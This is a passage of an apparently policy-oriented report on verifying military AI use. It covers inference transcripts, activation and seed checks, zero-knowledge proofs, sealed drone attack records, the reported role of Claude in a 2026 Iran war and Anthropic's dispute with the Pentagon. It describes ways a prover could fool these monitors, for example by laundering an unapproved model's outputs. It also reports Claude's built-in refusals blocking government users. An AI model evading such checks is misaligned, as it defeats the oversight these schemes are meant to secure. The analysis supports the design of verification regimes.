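1. People use models in many ways, in many places and on many kinds of equipment, and it is hard to write rules that take account of all these contexts.
2. The Verifier needs more private or secret information. A training record might reveal a company's methods, but a planning model's requests could reveal next week's offensive.
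3. A small amount of use may be enough to cause great harm, so the Verifier has to examine a large share of it.
4. Most methods of proving that a model really produced an answer are many times slower than producing the answer.

The need to examine a large share makes sampling expensive. Suppose an army's model gives a million answers a day, and 20 of them break the rules. If the Verifier checks a random 1% of the answers, its chance of seeing at least one of the 20 is

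1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

An officer might need only 20 answers from an AI model to plan an air raid. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them, a verifier checking answers at random would have to check about 14% of all answers. If only one answer broke the rules, the verifier would have to check 95% of them. By contrast, a secret training run large enough to matter leaves traces in many places.

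### Committing to answers and checking some of them later

Harack and colleagues adapt the method for checking training so that it also works for inference. Before running a model, the Prover writes an inference plan, which contains everything needed to run the model in a repeatable way. It identifies the model and the hardware, and it can limit the topics, the amount of computing and what each group of users may ask. While the model runs, the servers keep an inference transcript. A minimal transcript contains a fingerprint of the model, the input and output tokens, and some data about the exchange. A proof of inference is evidence that the transcript is accurate.

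Once both sides have inspected the servers and approved the plan, the check works much as it does for training. For each answer, the servers send the Verifier a hash of the transcript. The Verifier later picks a random subset of the hashes, when the Prover can no longer change the transcripts behind them. A trusted cluster repeats the inference for those transcripts, tests whether it followed the plan, and then deletes the transcripts. The Verifier also needs to keep secret exactly how the cluster tests for forbidden requests, because the Prover could otherwise word its requests to pass.

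The two sides can also agree on a delay. An army might accept checks on transcripts that are 90 days old, because by then an enemy could do little with the plans in them. The drawback is that the Verifier might not learn of a forbidden attack until three months after it happened.

Harack and colleagues accept that this scheme can't by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, because data can enter and leave through them. This is a serious limitation for checking military work, where a planning model may constantly query live databases.

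Such a check might support three claims: that an approved model ran, that it did a certain amount of inference, and that its answers served a permitted purpose. Researchers have made good progress on verifying which model ran, but much less on verifying the purpose.

### Did the approved model produce the answer?

Giving the model the same request again and comparing the answers is an unreliable test, because the answers often differ even when the operator is honest. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers sent a large Qwen model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though they had set it to always choose the most likely next token. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change one token, and every later token depends on that one.

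One way around this is to compare the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes an existing activation method, TOPLOC, which takes little storage and can detect a change of model, request or numerical precision. But the Verifier needs the weights and enough computing power to repeat the calculation. In an arms control agreement, this would have to happen in the trusted cluster. The activation method in *DiFR* detected changes as well as existing methods while sending 25–75% less data.

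Another way is to share the random seed. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a Verifier who knows the seed can predict nearly every choice an honest run would make. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that one such method could tell a model from a copy compressed to four bits per weight, using at most 300 tokens of output and no extra data. Its AUC was above 0.999, which means that, given a random compressed run and a random honest one, the test rates the compressed run as more suspicious more than 999 times in 1,000. A completely different model should be even easier to detect.

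Such accuracy might still be too low for judging single answers. If one honest answer in 1,000 failed the test, a Verifier who checked 14% of a million answers a day would have 140 false alarms daily. Judging answers in large batches would work better for detecting a model that the army substituted for a whole week, but not for finding 20 forbidden answers.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* points out that activations can show that a text is consistent with a pass through the model, but not that the model's own sampling produced it. An officer could therefore have an unapproved model write a target list, then run the list through the approved model to obtain valid activations. A shared seed makes this harder because the text must also match the choices that the seed determines.

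Zero-knowledge proofs would let the Verifier check an answer without seeing the weights, but they are slow. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives a proving time of hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. Proving a 500-token answer takes about 14 hours at 100 seconds per token and nearly six days at 1,000.

For models of up to 70 billion parameters, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by dividing the calculation into pieces and proving only a sample of them. The proof applies to a standardised version of the calculation with simplified weights. It can show that a replay was correct, but it is no evidence that the original run took place. The Verifier would therefore still need a hash from the time of the original answer, sent by equipment it trusts.

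### How much inference took place?

Suppose that a military data centre has a rack of 72 chips running a model with 100 billion parameters. At the speed assumed earlier, the rack's daily capacity is

72 × (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

2.5 × 10^21 FLOP ÷ (2 × 10^11 FLOP per token) ≈ 12 billion tokens

A million answers of 500 tokens total half a billion tokens, or 4% of that. Reading the requests takes more computation, and chips generate text less efficiently than they train, but much of the rack's capacity would probably remain unused. Power meters could reveal whether the army was using the spare capacity for a large job, such as training another model, but not whether it had hidden 20 answers, which would take the rack less than a tenth of a second.

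Counting what goes in and out makes more sense for small numbers of answers. Cankaya and colleagues' traffic-hashing device would do this for inference too. If every request has to pass through the device, the Verifier can draw its sample from a complete list.

The list would be complete only for that data centre. An army with an open-weight model could use a single undeclared rack to rank targets, which is well below the scale at which Baker and colleagues aim to detect violations.

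### What was the answer for?

*Sable* (2026) defines exactly what a proof of inference proves. The statement being proved consists of a commitment to the weights, the settings for choosing tokens, the request, the answer and a random number from the client. If the proof is valid, the Verifier can be nearly certain that this model, with these settings, gives this answer to this request. The statement doesn't include who asked or what they did with the answer, because those facts are not part of the calculation. Two armies can therefore have identical inference transcripts while only one complies, just as they can have identical training records.

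A rule might require a person to approve each attack. If a model ranks 40 possible targets, one army might have a colonel study the evidence for each and approve 12, while another might have a program forward the whole list to the artillery. To tell these cases apart, the Verifier needs to know who logged in, who approved what, when the guns fired and at which coordinates.

Armies could hash some of those records and submit them to random checks as well. Harack and colleagues mention rules that allow only particular users to make sensitive requests, which a login system can enforce. But login and approval records come from the army's own systems, which may run on equipment that inspectors haven't examined. Inspectors also can't tell from an approval record whether the person who gave the approval looked at the evidence first.

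States could instead write a rule about the content of requests, such as a ban on asking any model in an inspected data centre to rank sites for attack. An automated test could search the transcripts for such requests. This is probably the most that a Verifier could check by examining the computation alone, and it would make open and routine violations risky. But the rule would also forbid uses that a rule on human approval allows, and an army could disguise its requests. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying a technical rule doesn't show whether the rule serves its political aim.

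### Data centres in shipping containers

Militaries have a reason to keep inspectors away from their servers, since an enemy who knows where a data centre is can bomb it. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the servers in standard shipping containers. Engineers from both sides would inspect the hardware at a shared facility and fit each container with equipment to detect tampering. The military would then move the container to a secret location. The container would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it and that its chips were being used within the rules. The military would route these messages through its own network to hide their origin. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed time, the military would have to bring the container back.

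Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative and discuss three problems. The first is that the evidence might reveal the container's location. For example, a Verifier could set off a small earthquake and check when it appeared in the container's sensor readings. Seismic waves travel through the Earth's crust at roughly 6 kilometres per second, so a reading accurate to a tenth of a second would give the distance to within about 600 metres. A few earthquakes in different places would give the position. Readings accurate only to ten seconds would leave an uncertainty of about 60 kilometres, and shielding the container would also help hide its location.

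Repairs are also a problem, because AI chips often fail and nobody is allowed to open the container in the field. The army must either send it back or make do with fewer chips. An army may also refuse to commit to every byte its computers process, even in hashed form. The Verifier might then get only totals, which could reassure it a little but would not let it check individual answers.

The requirement to stay in contact would be hardest to meet in war, when enemies jam communications and units stop transmitting to avoid detection. If a container lost contact, the cause might be a violation or just a cut cable.

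The proposal fits some agreements better than others. If two states believed that developing new models shifts the balance of power between them far more than running existing ones does, they could allow only inference in the containers and keep all major training in large data centres at known locations. Each side could then inspect the other's training closely. An attack on the known sites would damage a state's ability to develop models but leave it able to run many of those it had, so neither side would gain much by striking first. Under such an agreement, though, the containers would serve mainly to prove that nobody was training models in them, and the army could use the models' answers as it liked.

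### Claude in the Iran war

The war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is the best-known case of an armed force using a large general-purpose model for targeting. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the contractor Palantir. Citing a Washington Post report, they say it generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They cite Pentagon data for a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

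The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Claude's contribution to particular strikes is much less clear, because the totals don't separate its suggestions from the work of Maven's other software and of human analysts.

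The totals also don't show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets. One officer reviewing a thousand targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, but 20 officers sharing the work around the clock would have about 29 minutes. A transcript of Claude's answers wouldn't settle this, because it wouldn't show how many people reviewed them.

The most serious dispute concerns the American strike on the school in Minab. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision, but Anthropic had no records of its own to check this. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was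 at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

If the Pentagon kept the inference transcripts, they could show whether Claude ranked the school as a target and whether the request had described it as a military building. This would help separate a mistake by the model from a mistake in the data it received. Investigators would still have to ask the officer who approved the strike what they knew.

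### What a supplier can see

If a state won't admit foreign inspectors, the company that supplies its model might be able to check for military use instead, but how much the company can see depends on where the model runs.

An AI supplier that can read users' requests may still not learn how they use the results. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had found and disrupted an account linked to Iran, according to Prokerala's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026). The account's users had compiled "targeting handbooks" on American naval forces from public sources, including names from the captions of military photographs and the transponder codes of ships and aircraft. They had also looked up known flaws in satellite terminals on ships. It was unclear whether Iranian forces had used the results in any operation.

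When Claude runs on a contractor's platform for the Pentagon, Anthropic can't read the requests. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor and has no direct view of how they use it. The contractor operates the platform, so it can more easily keep records, but it needs the Pentagon's permission to share them. Anthropic may have to rely on what it hears in conversation.

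A classified network adds secrecy rules to these limits. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to obtain a Top Secret facility clearance, but this didn't give it access to the Pentagon's requests. Claude Gov's monitor gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. Once the military has installed a model, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. The court called the company's rules on military use "a purely contractual limit".

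Trained refusals are an exception, because they are part of the weights and still work on a network that the supplier can't reach. This makes them useful to a supplier, but a commander who needs an answer won't want them. In the appeal described below, the judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

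### The dispute over Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic's terms forbade the Pentagon to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

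On 27 February 2026, the day before the war in Iran began, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase them out, so the military was still using Claude in Iran after the ban. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon's concern was reasonable because commanders and elected officials, rather than companies, answer for military decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the military call them in real time to request an exception to one of the restrictions. Waiting for a company's answer during a missile attack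 could be dangerous. A model that refuses a task halfway through an operation can also endanger the people relying on it.

Michael also made the broader claim that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence in court that it had no technical means of doing so, and the government did not rebut it. The government then argued that the company might deliberately corrupt a future version of the model. Judge Rita Lin replied that many suppliers of defence software could do the same.

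The two sides also disagreed about an episode that shows how little Anthropic knew. The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?*, which is sympathetic to the Pentagon, says Anthropic was reportedly unaware that Claude had been used in an operation in Venezuela and reportedly thought the use might have broken its terms. AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* argues that public statements by the president and General Caine had given the company good reason to ask. The court record describes what appears to be the same episode. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about an operation, and Michael cited this as grounds for distrust. He did not identify any attempt to stop the use, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

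The Pentagon treated a supplier's question as a sign of hostility, even though the supplier had no access to the requests. It would probably be more hostile to inspectors from a rival state. Still, delayed checks on hashed transcripts would avoid some of what the Pentagon objected to, because they would give nobody a veto over an operation.

American courts have so far ruled differently on the label, which the Pentagon imposed under two laws. On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and that insisting openly on contract terms is not sabotage. She also noted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

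The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the label under the other law, passed in 2018. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the majority's view that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk and had acted because of a contract term it saw as essential, not because of the company's political views. The majority left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

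On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work unless the full court decides otherwise.

Even a victory for Anthropic would not restore its restrictions. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Kane and Chaudhry write that on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies authorised to supply frontier models for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. A supplier that refuses to sell without a use rule can't stop the army from buying a similar model elsewhere.

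## Checking use on drones and other weapons

A drone can carry its own model and run it without a connection to anyone. Inspectors have no server to attach equipment to, as they would in a data centre, so the evidence travels with the weapon. Harack and colleagues consider four things that a state might try to prove about such a device:

1. The AI can't operate certain functions, such as firing.
2. The device has too little computing power to do what the rule forbids.
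3. An approved model is the one installed.
4. People have used the device within the rules.

Inspectors could examine what a weapon is able to do in peacetime, but proving how people used it takes evidence from the battlefield.

### Keeping the AI away from the trigger

Suppose a treaty lets AI fly a drone and aim its camera but requires a person to fire its weapon. The Prover could build the drone so that no wire or data link runs from the computer running the AI to the firing circuit. The Prover would then show the design to an agent of the Verifier, perhaps someone from a neutral country, who would also examine a real drone. The agent would have to repeat some version of this check on every drone of the same type.

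An inspector who examines a weapon learns whether the AI could have fired it on the day of the visit, but also sees the sensors, the radio and the guidance system, which the treaty doesn't cover. Harack and colleagues think states are unlikely to accept such inspections.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes inspecting only part of a weapon. A drone has many subsystems, such as navigation, fuel management and weapons release. The owner opens only the relevant ones to inspectors, as "verification zones", and keeps the rest closed, including the operating system. Inspectors assume that every closed subsystem contains AI and check only whether an order to fire could come from one. If weapons release accepts orders only from the operator's console, and inspectors can trace that connection, they don't need to read the fuel management software.

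A small program, called a checkpoint, would keep the zones apart by accepting or rejecting each instruction sent to an open zone. For example, it might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but reject that AI's order to fire. Inspectors could work out what a program this short will do by reading it, which even skilled engineers often can't do with a trained model.

Current weapons are not designed this way. Mittelsteadt warns that their subsystems may be too interconnected to separate, that checkpoints could slow the weapons down, and that showing code to outsiders makes hacking easier. Armed forces would probably have to introduce the new design gradually, as they replace old weapons.

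An army could also get around the separation by having a computer on the ground send the order to fire. The drone would pass inspection even though no person had approved the attack. Harack and colleagues still see some value in the restriction, because the drone would have to stay in contact with that computer and an enemy could jam the radio link. Some drones avoid jamming by communicating over a fibre-optic cable.

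### Drones with too little computing power

The Prover could instead show that a drone lacks the processing speed, memory, internal data links or electrical power to run forbidden software. The inspector would examine the drone's components rather than its code. The proof would still hold if the software changed, because a software update cannot add memory.

Mittelsteadt suggests a related check, in which inspectors look for AI chips. These chips perform many low-precision multiplications at once and have their memory close by. If the weapons subsystem has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably doesn't control it. Mittelsteadt recommends this only as a first pass, because an ordinary processor can also run AI, though more slowly, and may be fast enough for a small drone.

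Useful targeting models can be small enough to run on a drone's own computer, so a limit on computing power that excluded them might also exclude harmless functions, such as steadying the picture. The inspector would also learn how much data the drone can process and how much power it has, which would be useful to an enemy. Diplomats have also moved away from technical definitions of autonomy and, according to Harack and colleagues, now mostly discuss whether a weapon stays within a responsible chain of human command. An agreement on computing power is therefore a distant prospect.

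### Is the approved model still installed?

A treaty might allow only models that have passed agreed tests, such as a test of how often they mistake ambulances for armoured vehicles. The Prover would have to show that a model passed and that the same model is in the drone. Testing the model could work much like the checks on training. Showing that the tested model is the one in the drone is harder because the Prover can change the device after the inspector has verified it, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem.

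A ban on updates would solve this, but armies have good reasons to update a model, such as when the enemy changes its camouflage, snow falls, or engineers find that the model fires at decoys. A drone that still uses its spring model in winter may be less effective and more dangerous to civilians.

Mittelsteadt's simplest remedy is for inspectors to keep a hash of the code they approved and compare it with a new hash at the next visit. A small device on board could also calculate the hash from time to time and broadcast it. But altered software could send out the old hash, so the Verifier would have to trust the component that reads the memory, which is inside the Prover's weapon.

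Harack and colleagues describe three kinds of hardware that might justify this trust. The first is a chip that reports the fingerprint of the model it has loaded. The second is a chip that blocks any model without a licence to run on that particular chip. The third binds the model and the device together so that the device runs only that model and the model runs nowhere else, which would also rule out updates.

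The table follows one drone through the version that Harack and colleagues consider least speculative, with an update added.

| Step | What happens | Does the equipment exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A trusted cluster tests the model, and the Verifier records hash A of the file | Hashing is routine, but a cluster that rival states both trust has yet to be built |
| Pairing | Technicians load the file into the drone at a site that both sides have inspected, and confirm hash A | No such site is known |
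| Fingerprint | The drone's chip encrypts the model with its own secret key, and the Verifier records hash B of the encrypted file | No, the chip would need a new design |
| Update | The drone returns in November for a retrained model, which goes through the same steps, and hash C replaces B | No, it needs the same site and chip |
| Later check | An inspector reads the fingerprint of the drone or its wreckage and compares it with C | No, it needs a chip that the army can't cause to report falsely |

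An enemy that shoots down the drone can't read the encrypted file, but the fingerprint still shows which model was on board. The chip could derive its key from tiny manufacturing irregularities, and a small battery could power a circuit that destroys the key if anyone opens the case. Harack and colleagues estimate, very roughly and optimistically, that several years of focused work might produce such a system.

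Updates would make the whole scheme hard to sustain. If an army updates each of its 10,000 drones monthly, technicians would have to handle 120,000 visits a year, or about 330 a day. In a war, many units would install the new model in the field and report it later. The fingerprint would then fail to match, and the mismatch would look the same whether the new model was better at recognising ambulances or was one that the treaty forbids.

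Even a matching fingerprint proves only that the approved model is on the chip now. The army might have installed a different model for a single attack and then put the approved one back. To rule this out, the chip would have to keep a permanent list of every model it had loaded. That list still wouldn't include models run on a second computer hidden in the drone.

Mittelsteadt also proposes monitoring the faint electromagnetic signals that running electronics give off, known as Van Eck radiation. A sensor would learn the patterns that approved software produces and report any new ones, without reading any code. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time.

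Such measurements are much harder to take on a battlefield. Mittelsteadt notes that ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers could disturb the signals. If the sensor gave a false alarm on one flight in 1,000, an army flying 3,000 missions a day would get three false alarms, and each would show only that something had changed. Mittelsteadt accepts these limits because an alarm can still prompt a new inspection. Harack and colleagues call the method very speculative, especially when a state is actively trying to deceive.

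Mittelsteadt also suggests giving inspectors a scrambled copy of the code that still works but is meant to be impossible to understand. Inspectors could compare it directly with the code at their next visit. But in 2021 an expert needed only about a day to unscramble the best such code.

### Sealed records of each attack

Engineers could check use directly by building the rule into the weapon. Consumer GPS receivers already shut down above certain speeds or altitudes to keep people from using them to guide missiles. A drone's chip might likewise test the model and stop working if it broke a rule. Harack and colleagues point out that the tests would take up scarce computing power, that the Prover could study them inside its own drone and learn to evade them, and that armies may not tolerate a weapon that can switch itself off in combat.

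A less drastic proposal is to keep records and examine them later. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, developed this proposal for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. They concede that nobody can realistically prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous mode, because making a remotely controlled weapon autonomous may take only a software switch. So they would require proof that a person controlled each attack. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argues that this requirement could be practical to check even if a ban on "autonomous weapons" as such is not.

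The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator and the commander each have a physical key containing an identity code, and the weapon doesn't work without the keys.
2. The console records the images and data shown to the operator, the operator's commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. When the operator orders an attack, a "glass box" hashes the last stretch of this record and adds the time. The name refers to the box's open design, which anyone can examine. The state keeps the record itself.
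4. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon. That box separately detects the shot and logs when it happened.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit regularly, check that the boxes work, and copy the hashes and times.
6. If there is evidence that a weapon attacked on its own, the organisation asks the state for the record of that attack. The hash shows whether anybody has altered it.

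The recorded time of the order must be earlier than that of the shot. An order given at 14:03:07 may have caused a shot fired at 14:03:09, but it could not have caused one fired at 14:03:05. The console's hash on the weapon also shows that the console and the weapon were in contact.

Harack and colleagues think this needs no speculative technology and only small changes to how data moves through a weapon system. They worry about storage, however, particularly for weapons that may operate alone for months. Saving only the moments before each attack would help a great deal. Suppose that the record consists of two videos, each a minute long at five megabits per second:

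2 × 60 seconds × (5 × 10^6 bits per second) ÷ 8 = 75 MB

Records of this size for all 13,000 American strikes in the Iran war would take up about 1 TB, which fits on one ordinary disk. Adding 32-byte hashes would take less than half a megabyte more. Complete video from one drone for 30 days would take up 1.6 TB.

### What a genuine record can leave out

A hash can't prove that a record was truthful when it was made. An army could let software choose the target and when to fire, and have a clerk press the button when a light comes on. The video would still show a person giving the command. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a command was a particular person's action, and they describe their scheme as a first sketch.

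They try to reduce the problem by making the rule more precise. A Pentagon directive at the time required a human operator to "select" targets, but they found it unclear whether this meant moving a cursor over a target or just saying "Go". They propose separate, unmistakable actions for selecting a target and for firing. An inspector could look for both in the record. They would also require the commander to hold fire without enough information to tell soldiers from civilians independently of the machine's assessment. Someone with military experience would have to check this by judging what the commander could have made out on the screen.

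*Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), by the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), is a four-page guide for policymakers considering a treaty on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). It describes the difficulties of verification and possible solutions but doesn't propose a scheme of its own. Harack and colleagues cite it on the technical and operational difficulty of demonstrating human control and on concerns about sealed records. They themselves doubt records that an army stores centrally, because it may be unclear whether the data came from the weapon.

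A more basic problem is that an attack may leave no record. Gubrud and Altmann propose that states register every remotely operated weapon, so that wreckage without a glass box would itself be evidence of a violation. But investigators may find only a crater, and the suspected state can deny firing anything.

Gubrud and Altmann answer that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which a state could hardly hide. Gubrud adds that inspectors could visit the places where armed forces develop, build and store such weapons, and possibly examine some records at random. This argument is persuasive for a swarm meant to sink a fleet, but less so for a small drone with an adapted recognition model, which a few engineers could test on an ordinary training ground.

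Jamming makes both autonomy and cheating more attractive. When a drone loses its link, no operator can approve an attack and no hash can reach the weapon. Under Gubrud and Altmann's rule, the drone must then hold its fire. An army that secretly let its drones attack anyway would gain the most when jamming kept them from sending or receiving evidence.

The rule would also need exceptions. Gubrud and Altmann would let supervised defensive systems shoot down incoming missiles and shells automatically when people can't react in time, but would never let a machine decide to fire on people. They don't expect narrow exceptions to make verification much harder. Inspectors would still need records of what the system fired at, because an air-defence gun can also hit a crewed helicopter.

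### Why armies guard weapons more closely than servers

A rival may learn from information about a data centre where to aim a missile or how much computing an army has, but information about a drone can reveal how to defeat it. If the drone's model recognises tanks by the shape of their turrets, the rival can cover the turrets. Every drone with the same model has the same weakness, so one leaked test result could make thousands of them less useful. Harack and colleagues say that almost any detail of a weapon's design could, in theory, help an enemy find a countermeasure.

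The secrets are also harder to separate from the evidence on a drone than on a server. A trusted cluster can test a server's transcript and release only a yes or no, but somebody has to look at a drone's wiring, chips and sensors. Because weapons get lost in enemy territory, a design that protects secrets from inspectors must also protect them from enemy engineers who have plenty of time to study a captured drone.

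Arms control has dealt with similar problems. Harack and colleagues mention the equipment that inspectors used under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and a later method for comparing nuclear warheads without revealing their design. Similar methods might one day confirm that a drone matches an approved one. Harack and colleagues consider such methods for AI weapons theoretically possible but speculative.

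If each drone sent a hash after every flight, the Verifier could count the drones and see when they were busy. Harack and colleagues suggest sending the hashes in daily or weekly bundles instead. An army can use a structure called a Merkle tree to combine any number of hashes into one, so the Verifier receives a single short code whether 50 drones flew that week or 5,000. The army can later reveal one record and prove that it was part of the bundle.

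Rival states have agreed to limits on nuclear weapons but seldom on conventional ones. Harack and colleagues therefore expect any future limits to focus on AI weapons whose errors or misuse could cause the greatest harm. A government might let inspectors examine an autonomous missile battery to avoid an accidental war, but it has much less reason to let them examine a cheap drone.

### Waiting until the war is over

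As with server transcripts, an army may be more willing to open its weapon records once they are too old to help an enemy. Inspectors could agree to wait until the war ends if the army sends them hashes of the records during the fighting.

Investigators would also have time to review every strike rather than a sample. At 20 minutes per record, reviewing all 13,000 strikes of a war like the one in Iran would take about 4,300 hours, or a little over two years for one full-time reviewer. Harack and colleagues think that even checks made years later could deter some misuse and help new legal norms take hold.

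But a late check can't prevent a violation. Mittelsteadt quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, that effective verification must detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. A state that lets its drones choose their own targets and wins the war before the check has already had the benefit. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that other states may also have little confidence in a system that lets the Prover delay its proof for so long.

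The army may refuse to open its records after all, or say that a bomb destroyed them. The hash shows that a record once existed, but the record can't be recovered from it. A treaty could treat a missing record as a violation, or require encrypted copies to be kept in a neutral country, but the copies would give the army one more place to protect.

Some secrets would also remain sensitive after the war, because the same type of drone may stay in service for another decade and human reviewers would learn about its equipment and crews from the records. Harack and colleagues would prefer a computer to examine the records and release only the verdict. A program can easily confirm that an order came before a shot, but deciding whether an attack put civilians at excessive risk is a legal judgement, and they expect such requirements to be extremely difficult to turn into automated tests.

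### What the UN talks have produced

Most diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 its expert group affirmed eleven guiding principles, which call for humans to remain responsible and for states to review new weapons under international law. The principles are not binding and don't provide for inspections.

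Supporters of a binding treaty hoped for more from the member states' review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had published a working paper in August on what such a treaty should contain. But Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries agreed to keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that negotiators reached this compromise in the early hours of 21 November, and that countries have two years to suggest regulations, which could be binding or optional. Some negotiators said this was better than nothing and showed that the process still worked, but many humanitarian organisations and governments had wanted much more.

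By early December 2026, these talks had produced no binding rules on autonomous weapons and no agreed text that would let anyone verify compliance. Any rules produced in the next two years may still not include inspections. Harack and colleagues observed in 2025 that states favoured weak and very indirect verification, in which each government sets up its own procedures for following its own interpretation of the rules. Other governments see very little of how these procedures work in practice.

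A treaty without inspections could still have some effect. Gubrud and Altmann point out that the same convention's bans on blinding lasers and on weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays have no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. They don't think trust would be enough for autonomous weapons, because the military advantage of cheating could be large and a ban would be easy to break. They still recommend starting with a declared ban, to establish the norm and gain time to work out the checks.

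## Which military capabilities a training limit could hold back

If inspectors can't monitor how armies use AI models, states might still limit what armies can do with them by limiting which models exist. An army that adapts a model mostly teaches it new material and adds little general ability, so the result depends heavily on the base model. A cap on training therefore limits every military system built from future base models, including systems that inspectors never see.

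This is the best case for controlling military AI through training, because nobody has to detect an eight-hour fine-tuning job or open up a drone. For any particular military task, it depends on four premises:

1. The task needs a model that takes more computation to train than the cap allows.
2. Armies can't already get a model that is good enough.
3. The cap keeps its meaning. Developers don't find ways to train an equally good model with less computation, or to make up for a weaker model after training.
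4. The cap applies to armed forces and to the companies that train models for them.

### Which tasks need a large model?

Recognising targets from a drone doesn't. Suppose that a compact vision model needs 10^10 operations to examine one picture, and that engineers train it on 100,000 labelled pictures, going through the whole set 300 times. Training takes about three times as many operations per picture as examining it, because the program also has to work out corrections:

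3 × (10^10 FLOP) × (10^5 pictures) × 300 = 9 × 10^17 FLOP

One chip would finish this training in about 38 minutes at the speed assumed earlier, and a gaming computer a tenth as fast would take a little over six hours. The cap of 10^25 FLOP is 11 million times the computation required. This kind of training also needs much less computation than it used to. Lamberth and Scharre cite research which found that the computation needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, falling by a factor of about 4,000 over the nine years.

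Cyber operations are a better candidate, because stronger general models clearly do better at them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

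Still, an army can do some kinds of hacking without the best model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. The developers of the Firefox browser publish some security fixes before users receive the update. For six releases, GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the published fixes and wrote attacks that needed only one click from the victim. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

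Intelligence analysis tasks vary widely in difficulty. A small vision model can count vehicles in satellite pictures, and a small language model can find a passage in a field manual. Piecing together a rival's intentions from contradictory reports probably takes a much more capable model. On military multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 scored about six points higher than the adapted Salute-LLM. A cap that removed this advantage would still leave analysts with an assistant that is only somewhat worse.

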